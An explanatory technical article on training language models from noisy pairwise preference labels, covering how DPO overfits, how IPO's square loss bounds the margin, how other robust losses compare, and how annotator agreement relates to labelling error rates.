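# Noisy preference labels and the losses built to withstand them: DPO, the square loss of IPO, and their competitors

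## Pairwise labels, the DPO loss and two ways training can go wrong

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers apply it late in training, once the model can write fluent text and has been trained on example answers. Comparing two answers is often easier than writing a good one, so comparisons are relatively cheap to collect, and DPO uses them to update the model directly. In any such file of comparisons, some labels point to the worse answer, and others record one person's opinion on a question where people would disagree. DPO can fit both as though they were certain. Researchers have proposed several alternative loss functions (a loss function is the quantity that training reduces) to limit the damage, including a square loss known as IPO, but these losses do not all address the same problem.

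The unit of data is the preference pair, a prompt with two answers, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, a common source, holds about 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two answers and a label for the one a person preferred. The label doesn't record how strongly that person preferred it or whether another person would have agreed. Most pairs in preference datasets are once-labelled, meaning they have a single recorded label.

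The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. In *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024) define it as a generative model that takes a prompt and returns an output piece by piece, with a probability for each piece. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these probabilities. Because that product is very small, researchers work with its logarithm. The reference policy is the model before preference training.

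A policy trained hard to maximize a measure of quality can drift to answers on which the measure is no longer accurate, or collapse onto one high-scoring answer. To limit this, preference training usually penalizes the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the reference policy. This divergence is the average of log(policy probability / reference probability) over answers that the policy generates. It is zero when the two models agree, and a constant β sets the weight of the penalty.

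### From scores to a loss on pairs

DPO rests on the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which gives each answer a score s and sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 3 gives 95 per cent. Because each answer has only one score, the model assumes that all answers fall in a single order, so it cannot represent a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

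Before DPO, the standard recipe was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first trained a separate reward model to estimate the scores from preference pairs, then used reinforcement learning to find a policy that maximised

average score − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their starting point is that this objective has an exact solution:

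π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(s(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The probability that π_opt gives each answer y to the prompt x is the reference policy's probability times a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score, divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. The objective equals β log Z(x) minus β times the policy's KL divergence from π_opt, so it is highest when the policy matches π_opt. A large β keeps π_opt close to the reference policy.

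Nobody can compute Z(x) directly, because it sums over every possible answer. But taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

s(x, y) = β log[π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x),

and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. The term with Z(x) is identical for both answers, so it cancels. What remains is β times a quantity called the margin:

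h = log[π(chosen) / π(rejected)] − log[π_ref(chosen) / π_ref(rejected)].

The predicted probability that a person prefers the chosen answer is therefore σ(βh). The DPO loss is −log σ(βh) averaged over the dataset, and minimising it makes the recorded labels as probable as possible. An answer's implicit reward r is β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], and βh is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected one's.

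DPO's equivalence with RLHF applies to the optimal policy under each objective and requires preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry model. DPO never measures the KL divergence during training. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that losses of this type restrain the policy through the answers in the dataset, in a way that generally differs from the KL penalty in the original objective.

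Still, DPO worked. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, a share called the win rate, against 57 per cent for the reinforcement-learning baseline. Nathan Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF that people took until about the autumn of 2023 to find the data and settings that made DPO work, after which open models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 set off a wave of research.

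### One pair in numbers

In an invented example with β = 0.1, the reference policy gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected answer −38, so the rejected answer is about seven times more likely under that policy.

| State of the policy | Log-probability, chosen | Log-probability, rejected | h | σ(βh) | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −40 | −38 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
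| After one possible update | −38 | −41 | 5 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| After a different update | −43 | −46 | 5 | 0.62 | 0.47 |

Before training, the policy equals the reference policy, so h is zero regardless of which answer the reference policy makes more likely. After the first update, the policy's log-ratio is −38 − (−41) = 3 and the reference policy's is −40 − (−38) = −2, so h = 5. The implicit rewards are 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 for the chosen answer and 0.1 × (−3) = −0.3 for the rejected one. The policy now assigns the chosen answer twenty times the probability of the rejected one, but the predicted preference is only 62 per cent, because with a small β even a mild preference corresponds to a large shift in probabilities.

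The gradient, the direction in which training moves the model, raises the chosen answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's, with a weight of σ(−βh). This weight starts at 0.50 and falls to 0.38 by h = 5, but never reaches zero.

In the table's last row, both answers have become less likely than they were at the start, but the loss is the same as after the other update because DPO's loss depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) attributes to this the well-known tendency of the chosen answer's probability to fall during DPO training.

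### Too much certainty from correct labels

Overfitting here means treating a finite sample of labels as conclusive. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) defines the true preference p as the probability that a randomly drawn person picks one answer over the other. In its example, p = 0.8. Given unlimited labels on that pair, the DPO loss is lowest where σ(βh) = 0.8, which at β = 0.1 means h ≈ 13.9. The policy that minimises a loss given unlimited labels is called its population minimiser, and DPO's is sensible in this case.

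Real datasets have only one or a few labels per pair. If 80% of annotators prefer one answer, three annotators will all choose it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). When all the labels for a pair agree, as they always do when there is only one, the observed preference is 1, even if nobody mislabelled anything. No finite h makes σ(βh) equal 1, so the policy that best fits the data gives the rejected answer a probability of zero, however large β is.

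Preference accuracy, a common check, can miss this. It is the share of held-out pairs (pairs kept out of training) on which the implicit reward ranks the chosen answer higher. It depends only on the sign of h, so margins of 14 and 140 count the same.

Label noise, meaning labels that reverse the annotator's preference, is a separate problem that unlimited data does not fix. Suppose 90 per cent of people prefer A to B, and a fault in the collection process reverses one label in five at random. The share of labels favouring A is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and collecting more labels only estimates that share more precisely. DPO's population minimiser would still correctly rank A above B, but with a margin of about 10.5 instead of the 22 that clean labels would give. In this setting, random errors therefore make the margin too small, the opposite of what overfitting does.

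The two problems compound when a pair is labelled only once. If that label is wrong, DPO pushes the margin in the wrong direction without limit. A loss that stops at a finite margin limits the damage, but it still trains the model to favour the wrong response.

### Four kinds of label noise

The simplest assumption is that labels flip at random, with every label having the same probability ε of reversing the true preference, whatever the pair contains. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) use this model in *Provably Robust DPO* and require ε to be below one half, since at one half a label carries no information. They assume ε is known in their theory, but in practice they tune it by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. Random flips describe a slipped click or a column swapped in processing reasonably well.

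A fixed flip rate describes a tired reader less well. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) let the flip probability depend on the pair. They assume that the annotator first forms a sound preference, and that an outside cause, such as distraction or tampering, may then reverse the recorded label. They estimate the chance of reversal from the answers' lengths, how improbable the text is under the model, and the implicit rewards, reasoning that long or convoluted answers are harder to judge. Flips may also be more likely when the choice is close. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) applies this idea to labels that record which of two pairs shows the stronger preference. Its noise model reverses these labels more often when the two strengths are nearly equal.

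Competent annotators can disagree about an ambiguous pair without either label being an error. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) manually analyzes two datasets and traces such disagreements to differences over length, format, personal taste and how a model should refuse a request. The Bradley-Terry model can already represent this disagreement by giving the two answers nearly equal scores. Problems arise when only one label is recorded and the model is fitted as if that label were the whole distribution. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, define the two kinds of noise separately. Labels in their "mislabeled" data flip at rate ε, while in their "uncertain" data the annotator picks the better answer with probability σ(score difference / ω), so a larger ω brings every choice closer to a coin flip.

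Researchers disagree about whether ambiguity counts as noise. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) defines noise as unwanted variation that hides a true label, and classes disagreement rooted in people's beliefs and experience as signal worth keeping. Xu and colleagues treat a flip probability of 0.5 as a mark of inherent ambiguity, and their method gives such a pair no weight. This is reasonable if the aim is to recover one correct ranking, but it discards useful information if a developer wants to learn how people are split. The definition also affects estimates of how common noise is. *ROPO* (2024), which cites studies putting preference noise at 20 to 40 per cent, counts both incorrect and ambiguous preferences as noise.

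Systematic bias means that labels err in a consistent direction, for instance towards longer answers. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a taxonomy of annotator disagreement, separates systematic from random variation because the distinction determines whether a model can learn a source of disagreement as a pattern. If labels are biased towards length, the policy learns to write longer answers. Adding annotators does not help if they share the bias, and automated judges can have it too. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4, when asked only which summary was better, favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. It gave DPO a win rate of 47 per cent against the reinforcement-learning baseline, while human judges gave it 58 per cent. When the question also asked which summary was more concise, GPT-4's figure rose to 54 per cent.

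### The losses in brief

Tang and colleagues point out that several preference losses are old classification losses applied to the same quantity, βh. Other losses change the label, the unit of comparison or the weight of each pair.

- DPO uses the logistic loss, −log σ(βh).
- IPO (Identity Preference Optimisation), from Azar and colleagues, penalises the squared distance of h from a finite target margin, 1/(2β), which at β = 0.1 is 5, exactly where the worked pair stands after its update.
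- cDPO (conservative DPO), which Mitchell proposed in 2023, assumes a flip rate ε and mixes the loss for the recorded label, with weight 1 − ε, with the loss for the opposite label, with weight ε.
- rDPO (robust DPO), from Chowdhury and colleagues, subtracts the opposite label's loss where cDPO adds it, and rescales the result so that random flips cancel on average.
- BCO (Binary Classifier Optimization), from Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, classifies each answer separately as good or bad, with a loss that is always higher than DPO's on the same pair.
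- NCA (Noise Contrastive Alignment), from Chen and colleagues, fits the absolute likelihood of each answer, where DPO fits only the relative likelihood of the two.
- Methods that weigh each pair, such as the FA-DPO of Xu and colleagues, estimate how trustworthy each individual label is and shrink, cancel or reverse its influence accordingly.

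## How often preference labels are wrong or divided

Setting ε for cDPO or rDPO requires a rough estimate of how many labels are wrong, and most published estimates start from how often annotators agree. The first version of *ROPO* reported agreement of 57 to 76 per cent and concluded that roughly 25 to 45 per cent of preference labels are noise. The second range is approximately 100 minus the first, but this subtraction gives an annotator's error rate only if the labels used for comparison are always right. The team's own measurement used Reddit TL;DR, a collection of forum posts with pairs of summaries. People labelled 200 pairs, and two language models, Llama-2-70B and Qwen-Max, labelled 1,000.

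### Where the usual figures come from

One of the studies behind the 20 to 40 per cent in *ROPO*'s later version is *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024). It defines a noisy preference as one that departs from the ground truth, such as a domain expert's choice, and reports that 19 to 37 per cent of crowd workers' labels on MT-bench, a set of 80 two-part questions for testing chatbots, are noisy. It cites *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which found that two people judging the same MT-bench answers agreed 81 per cent of the time when ties were left out and 63 per cent when ties counted. The 19 and 37 per cent are therefore the rates at which two people disagreed, not the rates at which labels departed from a ground truth. Zheng and colleagues also describe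 these votes as coming from experts, and their crowdsourced votes came from a different platform, Chatbot Arena.

The 37 per cent figure is the harder of the two to defend, because people choosing at random among three verdicts would agree only a third of the time, and a vote for "tie" against a vote for A is not a reversed preference. The figures for AI labels appear to come from the same subtraction. GPT-4 matched the human votes 85 per cent of the time without ties, and Gao and colleagues list 15 per cent as the low end of AI noise on MT-bench. This method gives GPT-4 a lower error rate than the people whose votes it was scored against.

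*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) cites 63 per cent agreement between Anthropic's researchers and their crowd workers, and about 73 per cent among the labellers who produced OpenAI's training data. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) found that human annotators agreed with domain experts about 70 per cent of the time, and a group of AI annotators agreed with them about 64 per cent of the time. *TaP* (2025), which builds preference datasets with language models, checked 300 samples and found agreement close to 80 per cent between people, up to 90 per cent between a person and a model, and above 90 per cent between models.

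### From agreement to a flip rate

Suppose every pair has one correct label, and two annotators each get it wrong with probability ε, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate a is

a = (1 − ε)² + ε²,

and solving for the smaller root gives

ε = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2.

| Comparison | Agreement | 100 − agreement | Implied ε |
|---|---|---|---|
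| *ROPO*, highest | 76% | 24% | 14% |
| *ROPO*, lowest | 57% | 43% | 31% |
| MT-bench, two people, no ties | 81% | 19% | 11% |
| OpenAI's labellers | 73% | 27% | 16% |
| *TaP*, two people | about 80% | about 20% | about 11% |

The implied error rates are lower than the disagreement rates because only one of the two labels in a disagreement is wrong. At 76 per cent agreement, annotators disagree on 24 per cent of pairs, so the wrong labels in those pairs make up 12 per cent of all labels. Pairs on which both annotators erred, and therefore agreed, add another 2 per cent, which brings the implied error rate to 14 per cent.

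When annotators are compared with experts, the two error rates differ, so the agreement rate is a = (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) + ε₁ε₂. If the experts in *Reward-Robust RLHF* never err, 70 per cent agreement means that the annotators are wrong 30 per cent of the time. If the experts err on one pair in ten, the annotators' error rate is 25 per cent.

### What breaks the conversion

The formula assumes that each pair has a correct label. Suppose instead that nobody makes mistakes and that a share q of people prefer A to B. Two people drawn at random then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is the same expression. So 76 per cent agreement is equally consistent with annotators who mislabel 14 per cent of pairs and with annotators who make no mistakes but split 86 to 14 on every pair.

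Shared bias, by contrast, hides errors. In an invented dataset, the longer answer is worse on 20 per cent of pairs, and both annotators choose it anyway. On the other 80 per cent, each annotator errs independently 5 per cent of the time. They agree on 92 per cent of all pairs, for which the formula gives an error rate of 4 per cent, but the true rate is 24 per cent.

This matters most for AI annotators. *TaP* treats its high agreement figures as a sign that model labels reliably reflect human preferences. Its comparisons of people with models support that, but agreement between models is weak evidence, since models with similar training may well share biases. The lower match with experts in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* suggests that model labels are less reliable, although the tasks and models differ.

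Measured agreement can also depend heavily on how ties are scored. In *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025), GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 judged the same pairs of simulated interviews, and GPT-4o called a tie in 32 per cent of comparisons. Across six types of comparison, the two models agreed between 30.5 and 76.5 per cent of the time if a tie had to match a tie, and between 86.5 and 99 per cent if a tie counted as agreeing with any verdict.

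Researchers often report Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance: κ = (observed − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). However, κ can be low despite near-perfect agreement when almost every label is the same. In a check of *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for when an assistant should apply a user's stated preferences, one annotator accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199. Raw agreement was 99.5 per cent, but κ was zero because annotators accepting items at those rates would agree 99.5 per cent of the time by chance.

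### People who disagree with themselves

Asking the same person twice is a better way to separate error from taste. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair drew on stored facts about them. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices, and picked the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 per cent.

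Differences in taste between people cannot explain this, because each participant was both the annotator and the user. If every repeat had been a choice between two answers, the formula would give an error rate of 20 per cent. But the scale also offered "about the same", so some changes may have been switches to that option rather than reversals. The estimate is also rough because there were only ten participants.

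*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, where people gave scores rather than choosing between answers. It counted scores on similar prompts as conflicting if they were at least 15 points apart. The median PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they had rated, and the median PluriHarms annotator on about a third. These figures are not flip rates, because a person may have good reason to score similar prompts differently. But they suggest that removing a few careless annotators would leave most of the inconsistency in place.

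### Why annotators disagree

*Diverging Preferences* is the most detailed study covered here of why annotators disagree. It used the individual votes behind two datasets that had previously released only combined labels: MultiPref, with about 10,000 pairs and four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, with about 12,000 pairs and three to five annotators per pair. Annotators diverged on 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs, after the researchers set aside pairs where every vote was a tie or a slight preference. On 11 per cent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 per cent of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one answer while others significantly preferred the other.

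The researchers then read samples of these pairs and assigned causes. A pair can have several, so the columns do not add up to 100 per cent.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
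| Errors or invented facts in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server. In one answer the model introduced itself as a server, and in the other it displayed a command prompt, both fair readings of the request. Annotators disagree over values mainly when a model refuses a request. Disagreements involving safety refusals made up 16 per cent of the MultiPref sample and none of the HelpSteer2 sample, so the mix of causes depends on what users asked.

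The last row is the closest to annotator error, since one person may miss a false statement that another catches. Multiplying its figure by the share of divided pairs gives between 5 and 6 per cent of all pairs in either dataset, far below the usual 20 to 40 per cent. Mistakes could be more common than this, because a pair never enters the sample if all the annotators miss the same false statement. The researchers could also see only the answers, not the annotators' reasons, so they would probably record a careless click as a disagreement about length if the answers differed in length. When three of the researchers assigned causes to the same pairs, they agreed only moderately, with κ just under 0.6. The study makes a good case that most disagreement has a sensible explanation, but it cannot show that each dissenting annotator had that explanation in mind.

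### Errors cluster on close pairs

Real labels don't fit a fixed flip rate well either. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 and people agreed about 70 per cent of the time when the two models being compared were similar in quality, and almost always when one was much better. The repeat judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* show a similar pattern: participants repeated 34 of 46 strong preferences (74 per cent) and 17 of 29 slight ones (59 per cent). In so small a sample, that gap could easily be due to chance, but it led the researchers to train and test their model only on strong preferences. Agreement also varied by question in *PairPref*, whose annotators agreed 99 per cent of the time on whether a user's preference applied to a situation, but selected exactly the same set of acceptable replies in only 62 per cent of cases.

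*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* notes that most pairs show only a weak preference because both answers usually come from the same model.

The conversion from agreement to error rate changes if the error rate ε varies from pair to pair. If ε never exceeds one half and the two annotators still err independently on any given pair, the average flip rate lies between the formula's value and 100 minus agreement. At 76 per cent agreement, that range is 14 to 24 per cent. The average reaches 24 per cent only if annotators guess on 48 per cent of pairs and never err on the rest. *ROPO*'s subtraction is right in that extreme case, but all the "wrong" labels then fall on pairs where annotators were guessing.

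The evidence on which features of an answer cause labelling errors is firmer for AI judges than for people. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing numbered lists and padded each with a reworded copy of its own list. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91 per cent of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9 per cent of the time. When the researchers swapped the order of two deliberately similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65 per cent of cases and Claude-v1 in 24 per cent. These models date from 2023, so the rates are weak evidence about current judges, but the results show that label errors can depend on length and position rather than being random.

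For human annotators, much of the case is still assumption. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work to link their predictors, such as length, to difficult judgements, but do not measure the link on annotators. In *PORT*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) likewise assume, in one of the noise models they train against, that labels flip more often on close pairs. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) name confident wording as another superficial cue and treat near-ties separately from reversed labels. Earlier work had found that annotators generally prefer longer answers, but *Diverging Preferences* reports that individuals often disagree about how much detail they want, so a label that favours the longer answer may reflect a bias or a sincere choice.

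### What a single label hides

In the earlier example, random labelling errors cut the share of labels favouring A from 90 to 74 per cent. A population in which 74 per cent of people prefer A, labelled without mistakes, would produce the same data. We could not tell the two populations apart by collecting more pairs of the same kind, each labelled once, but the margin used in training should reflect 90 per cent support for the first population and 74 per cent for the second.

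A second annotator can show that people disagree about a pair, but not why. Asking the same annotator again helps to distinguish inconsistency from a stable difference of taste, and checking against facts or an expert can expose a mistake that all the annotators share. Few preference datasets include any of these repeat labels or checks. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), which aims to match how people split on each pair, could use only the smaller part of Reddit TL;DR that has at least two labels per comparison. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out samples with high disagreement, so it shows less division than the annotators expressed.

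The information in extra labels is also easily lost. Majority voting, the usual way to combine them, reduces a three-to-one split to a single label. *Diverging Preferences* found that even standard reward models trained on every annotator's vote favoured one answer on divided pairs about as strongly as on pairs where people agreed. Models trained to predict a distribution of scores for each answer were better at distinguishing the two kinds of pair.

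## Theory: why DPO overfits and how the square loss of IPO limits it

When a pair has been labelled only once, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin h grows. In an analysis first posted in October 2023, Azar and colleagues traced this to a single function in the objective that DPO optimises, and replacing that function gives IPO. Their argument is mathematical, and their simulations use three or four possible answers instead of a language model.

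### A general objective

Fix a prompt, and let µ be the distribution that generated the answers in the dataset. Write p(y ≻ y′) for the true preference for answer y over answer y′. Azar and colleagues look for the policy that maximises

average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy),

where y comes from the policy and y′ from µ. The first term favours answers that beat those in the dataset. Ψ, the Greek letter psi, stands for any function that never falls as the preference rises. The choice of Ψ decides how much each gain in preference is worth.

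DPO corresponds to the log-odds function, Ψ(q) = log(q / (1 − q)). Under the Bradley-Terry model, p(y ≻ y′) = σ(s(y) − s(y′)). The log-odds function undoes the sigmoid, so Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) = s(y) − s(y′). Averaging over y′ gives s(y) minus the average score of answers from µ. That average doesn't depend on the policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. Dropping it leaves the RLHF objective, which has the same optimum as DPO.

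The log-odds function rises very steeply near 1. Moving from 50 to 90 per cent support adds 2.2 to the log-odds, while moving from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds 2.3. The objective therefore rewards an increase from 990 to 999 supporters in a thousand slightly more than an increase from 500 to 900.

### What a preference of 1 does

The general objective has the same exact solution as RLHF, except that g(y), the average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) over answers y′ from µ, takes the place of the score. The optimal margin between two answers is therefore

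h = (g(y) − g(y′)) / β.

For DPO under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the log-odds of the preference divided by β. A larger β shrinks this value when the log-odds are finite. But at a preference of 1 the log-odds are infinite, so the value is infinite for any β, even one so large that a preference of 0.99 would barely move the policy.

*New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) proves that DPO's optimum returns to the reference policy as β grows, provided every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. The paper adds that a dataset with only one label per prompt breaks this condition, as is the case for several public datasets.

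If every person really would prefer the same answer, an infinite margin is the correct optimum for the RLHF objective under the Bradley-Terry model. The DPO loss is identical when the dataset contains just one person's choice, but Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, warn against confusing the two cases. In the second, the right response is to estimate the preference better, for instance by collecting more labels.

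### Why a separate reward model helps

RLHF optimises the same objective as DPO from the same labels, so it should face the same problem. Azar and colleagues think it is more robust in practice because the reward model underfits. On a pair with an observed preference of 1, the best-fitting gap between the two rewards is infinite, but developers regularise their reward models, so the trained model gives a finite gap. If that gap is 3, the optimal margin is 30 at β = 0.1 and 3 at β = 1, so the KL penalty works as intended. DPO has no separate reward model to limit the gap before it is divided by β.

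DPO's overfitting is compatible with its equivalence to RLHF. Azar and colleagues show that the equivalence holds even for preferences that don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, as long as some finite set of scores fits them best. The datasets on which DPO overfits drive the scores to infinity, so they fail this condition and the theorem doesn't apply to them.

The explanation is plausible, but the paper supports it with earlier accounts of reward-model training rather than an experiment, and acknowledges that early stopping can curb the overfitting. In practice, runs seem to stop well short of the optimum. Chen, Malladi and colleagues used DPO to train Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on Anthropic's preference data. When the held-out loss was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the training pairs that the reference policy ranked incorrectly. The theory describes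 the policy that DPO approaches if training continues, and how close a given run gets depends on its length and learning rate.

### Deriving the square loss

IPO sets Ψ(q) = q, the identity function, which gives the method its name. The first term of the objective is then the probability that the policy's answer beats an answer from µ, so it cannot exceed 1. Any bounded Ψ would keep the KL penalty effective, and the identity is a particularly simple one.

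Write w(y) for the probability that y beats an answer drawn from µ. Hu and colleagues describe IPO's objective as ordinary RLHF with w(y) as the reward, so a developer could estimate w with a model and then run reinforcement learning. Azar and colleagues wanted to avoid both steps, as DPO does. With the identity for Ψ, g(y) is simply w(y), so the optimal margin of y over y′ is

h_opt(y, y′) = (w(y) − w(y′)) / β.

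Since w lies between 0 and 1, no margin in the optimal policy can be larger than 1/β.

DPO's derivation would now put these log-ratios into the Bradley-Terry model. IPO treats them as the targets of a regression instead. For any policy π with margins h(y, y′), the loss is

L(π) = average of [h(y, y′) − (w(y) − w(y′))/β]²,

with y and y′ both drawn from µ. It is zero at the optimal policy. Azar and colleagues prove that it has no other minimum, provided that µ and the reference policy can produce exactly the same answers. The proof works with logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities. The loss is quadratic in the logits, and the only change to them that leaves every margin alone is to add the same constant to all of them, which doesn't alter the policy either.

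The dataset doesn't contain w, only labels. Let I be 1 if the annotator preferred y and 0 if the annotator preferred y′. The next step replaces the unknown difference w(y) − w(y′) with I:

average of [h(y, y′) − I/β]².

The replacement is valid only as an average over all pairs, not for each individual pair. If two answers are equally good, the difference between their win probabilities is 0, but I averages 0.5. Write h(y, y′) as f(y) − f(y′), where f(y) is the log of the policy's probability for y divided by the reference policy's. When we expand the two squares, they differ only in a constant and in the term that multiplies h by the target. In the version with labels, f(y) is multiplied by y's chance of winning, w(y), while −f(y′) is multiplied by the chance that y′ loses, 1 − w(y′). Because y and y′ are drawn independently from the same distribution, these add up to the average of (2w(y)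 − 1)·f(y). The version with the true win probabilities gives the same average, so the same policy minimizes both losses.

Finally, each labelled pair can enter the loss twice, once with the chosen answer first and I = 1, and once with the rejected answer first and I = 0. If h is the margin of the chosen answer, the average of the two terms is

½[(h − 1/β)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2β))² + 1/(4β²).

The last term is constant, and dropping it leaves the IPO loss, **(h − 1/(2β))²**, whose target margin is halfway between 0 and 1/β. The conference version of the paper multiplies this loss by β, while other versions, such as the one in *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), omit the factor. The factor doesn't move the minimum, but it scales the gradient, so a learning rate that suits one version may not suit the other.

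Whether labels can replace win probabilities also depends on how the pairs were sampled. For pairs drawn from a distribution other than µ, *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) uses a version of the loss that compares each of the two answers with a third answer drawn from µ. Datasets such as UltraFeedback, which takes the answers to each prompt from four different models, don't sample answers independently from one distribution. IPO still gives every pair a finite target, but the proof that it finds the best policy for the stated objective doesn't cover such datasets.

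### How the two losses treat one pair

IPO's push on h is proportional to the distance from the target, and it reverses once h passes the target. At β = 0.1 the target is 5. If h reached 10, IPO would pull it back, while DPO would still push it up with a weight of 0.27, down from 0.50 at the start. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, credits the square with keeping the policy's log-ratios near those of the reference policy.

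The table shows the margin that minimizes each loss at β = 0.1 when unlimited labels compare the same two answers and a fraction p of people prefer the first. DPO's margin is the log-odds of that preference divided by β. IPO's margin is the average of a target of 1/(2β) for people who prefer the first answer and −1/(2β) for everyone else, which is (2p − 1)/(2β).

| True preference p | Log-odds | DPO margin | IPO margin |
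|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 29.4 | 4.5 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 69.1 | 4.99 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | 5.0 |

If 80 per cent of people prefer an answer and the only label comes from one of them, the target margin is 5 instead of 3 under IPO, and infinite instead of 13.9 under DPO. One label doesn't show how strong the preference is, so both margins are wrong, but IPO's error is bounded.

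The same β gives different strengths of training under the two losses. At β = 0.1, IPO's margin for a preference probability of 0.8 is less than a quarter of DPO's. Comparing the losses at a single β therefore confounds the shape of the loss with how far it lets the policy move.

### Three answers worked by hand

Azar and colleagues illustrate the difference with a dataset, D1, of three comparisons: a beats b, b beats c, and a beats c. The reference policy gives each answer a probability of one third.

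Let u be the margin of a over b and v the margin of b over c, so that the margin of a over c is u + v. IPO would like all three to equal t = 1/(2β), which is impossible, since u = v = t would make the third margin 2t. It minimises

(u − t)² + (v − t)² + (u + v − t)².

Setting the two derivatives to zero gives 2u + v = 2t and u + 2v = 2t, so u = v = 2t/3 = 1/(3β). The margins between neighbouring answers are below the target, and the margin of a over c is above it. The formula for the optimal policy gives the same result. If we count a comparison of an answer with itself as half a win, the probability of beating a random answer is 5/6 for a, 1/2 for b and 1/6 for c. These probabilities differ by 1/3 between neighbours, and dividing by β gives 1/(3β).

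| β | Gap between neighbours | IPO: a | IPO: b | IPO: c | DPO: a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.33 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 1 |

DPO can keep lowering its loss by raising all three margins together, so for any value of β it can converge only to a policy that assigns probability 1 to a.

The paper's simulations agree with this calculation. The policy consisted of three adjustable numbers, one per answer, which a softmax function converted into probabilities. The researchers trained it for 18,000 steps with Adam, a standard optimiser, using a learning rate of 0.01 and nine randomly drawn comparisons per step. The results of each run varied very little across 10 random seeds. DPO always converged to a policy that gives only answer a, whereas IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was large.

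At β = 0.1, though, IPO also assigns 96 per cent of the probability to answer a, based on three labels. The square loss lets developers control how far the policy moves, but they still have to choose a sensible β.

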